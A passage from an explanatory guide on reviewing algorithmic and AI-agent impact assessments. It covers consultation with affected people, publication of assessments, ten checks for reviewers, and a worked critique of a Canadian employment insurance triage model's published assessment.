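An assessor can reduce harm without predicting every step an agent will take. In the housing case, withdrawing a permission prevents some harms whatever the agent does, and regular checks can catch others during use. These measures would be more useful than a long list of imagined behaviours.

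### What consultation adds

People affected by a system may see harms that its operators miss. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied a Canadian system that sorts temporary resident visa applications by risk. They compared the immigration department's assessment and its peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

The study found three gaps. Applicants couldn't tell from the published documents how officials judged their cases, so they tried to work it out by comparing results. The department described one uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended on their nationality and circumstances. The assessment also didn't adequately cover waiting, which was a harm in itself because people couldn't plan their work or family life.

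Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, and some may have blamed the software for an officer's decision. The comparison suggests what the department could have learned from applicants, but it can't show that consulting them would have improved the system. An assessor who considers only whether a decision is correct will miss the harm caused when a correct decision arrives six months late.

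The EU AI Act encourages deployers to consult affected people but doesn't require them to. ECNL gives the example of a welfare system, where migrant organisations could point out language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing arrangements that lead to wrongful refusals. An ordinary test might not include such cases.

The effect of consultation is hard to measure, but a reviewer can check whether it changed anything. If the housing office held ten meetings with tenants and changed nothing, it should at least be able to explain why it rejected each suggestion.

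### What publication adds

Secret assessments do little to help the people they are meant to protect. Canadian immigration lawyers had tried for years, with little success, to obtain the immigration department's analyses of how its systems affect different groups. When the department published one, for a tool that sorts young people's work permit applications, the lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Kaye reports that one of these lawyers, William Tao, uses the department's assessments as his main public source on such systems.

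Publishing information about an AI system doesn't by itself give anyone a way to object to its use. Das, Tessono and colleagues say Canada's AI register offers "visibility without contestability". About a quarter of its entries don't specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the output. A reader may learn that a system exists but still be unable to tell whether it affected their case.

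The EU's rules will leave larger gaps. Public authorities must publish a summary of their FRIA in an EU database, but banks and insurers don't have to. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a part of the database that the public can't see. ECNL advises campaigners to request the full documents under freedom of information laws.

Organisations have some legitimate secrets. For example, a housing office shouldn't publish the exact pattern its agent uses to flag possibly forged payslips. Publication may also tempt authors to write blandly, because a journalist could quote any risk they admit. ENNHRI recommends interpreting the exceptions narrowly and publishing the fullest version possible. A reviewer should still see the complete text. ENNHRI counts at least 15 national human rights institutions with powers under the AI Act to request such documents.

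### Ten checks for a reviewer

To judge an assessment of an agent, a reviewer needs the finished document, a current copy of the agent's access settings, the original test results, and the dates of the contract and the launch. The checks below draw on ECNL's signs of a weak FRIA and the questions Skoric and colleagues proposed, with some additions for agents.

1. Whom could the system harm, and how? It is a sign of failure if the authors mention only "clients" or "the public" and name no group that could lose anything.
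2. How will the organisation know whether the benefits have arrived? "Better service" is too vague without a starting figure, a target and a date.
3. Do the permissions match the description? The assessment fails if the agent can do more than the authors say, for example if the housing agent can still read all 40 fields in a file when the description lists nine.
4. What did the testers test, and what do their figures mean? Results from a different model version, or from a model without its tools, don't count. Neither does "90% accurate" if nobody explains what the 90% refers to.
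5. Does each risk rating have its own reason? Authors who use the same sentence to justify several ratings have probably not considered them separately.
6. Does each safeguard act on a particular harm, with a named person and a deadline? Warning signs include general promises of staff training and a bare assurance from the supplier.
7. Can someone whom the system has harmed find out and object? A right of appeal is worth little if nobody tells people about the decision.
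8. What changed because of consultation? The authors fail this check if they spoke only to colleagues, or listed outside comments without responding to them.
9. Could the assessment have ended in refusal? Look for a contract signed before the work began, or for a claim to have considered alternatives that doesn't name any.
10. When will someone look at it again? There should be a date and a list of changes that would reopen the assessment sooner.

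A reviewer should consider how serious each failure is rather than just count the passes. An office can quickly add a missing review date, but if it tested the wrong model version, it has no evidence for most of its ratings and should postpone the launch. A good way to start is to trace the most serious harm through the document, from the permission that makes it possible to the safeguard, the test and the person responsible. It also helps to compare answers from different pages, because even a reviewer without technical training can spot contradictions.

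### A published Canadian assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a real assessment that readers can practise judging. It covers an older machine learning system for employment insurance. The system only sorts cases, so it is not an agent, but most of the checks still apply.

When new information about a claim arrives, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 such recalculations a year since 2013, rising to over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would increase the benefit, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, so that officers can concentrate on the others.

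The department scored the system at 30 points, which put it at Level I, the lowest. At that level, the system needed no peer review or notice to claimants and could make decisions without direct human involvement.

Some of the answers are useful. The department explains the model's three categories plainly and identifies the worst case, in which someone entitled to more money is classed as "no change". Staff make random manual checks, and an officer recalculates the benefit if a claimant enquires. The system also keeps a record of which version it used for each decision. The ten checks nevertheless reveal many gaps:

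| Check | What the department recorded | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The worst case for a claimant | Which claimants the model is most likely to miss |
| Benefits | A smaller backlog and better service | A target and a date |
| Permissions | The system connects to other IT systems | Another answer describes a closed system with no connections |
| Tests | A 90% rate for identifying unchanged benefits | What the 90% refers to, and how many cases staff tested |
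| Ratings | "Little to no impact" in all five areas | Separate reasons for most of the ratings |
| Safeguards | Random manual checks | How many, and what error rate would stop the system |
| Objections | A process for challenging decisions | A way for claimants to learn that the system closed their case |
| Consultation | Five groups inside government | Anyone outside it |
| Refusal | Staff considered alternatives without automation | What the alternatives were |
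| Review | The version of the questionnaire | The date of the assessment and of the next review |

The department pasted one paragraph about reducing the backlog into its answers to six questions. Two of these covered people's rights and their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. A shorter backlog may be a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't explain why a mistake would have little effect on a claimant's rights. The department also used another answer twice, to explain the ratings for health and for the environment.

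Readers have to infer even the assessment's date. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, the same version that Johnson and Heidari gave their students. The government released that version in March 2023 and Kaye listed the assessment in August 2024, so the department must have completed it between those dates.

The 90% figure could mean two different things. It could mean that 90% of the cases the model marks "no change" really need none. In that case, 10,000 of every 100,000 cases it marks that way are mistakes, and some of the people affected are owed money. The figure could also mean that the model marks 90% of the cases that need no change correctly. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 cases need none. The model would correctly mark 72,000 of them, and the figure would be 90% whether it wrongly marked 1,000 or 10,000 of the other 20,000.

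The department relies partly on claimants to ask about their cases. But the model focuses on claims that have ended or gone dormant, and people who no longer receive a benefit have little reason to contact the office. They may not know that a former employer has sent new information.

The department may have better evidence that it hasn't published. For example, it says it has a documented process for testing the data for bias, but that the process is not public. The answers may also be short partly because the form has few requirements for a Level I system. Still, a reader can't tell from the document how many people the system leaves underpaid.

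The department could estimate the underpayment rate by having officers recalculate a random sample of 1,000 closed cases. If 20 of those claimants were owed money, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 3%. That would mean about 1,000 to 3,000 underpaid claimants for every 100,000 cases closed.
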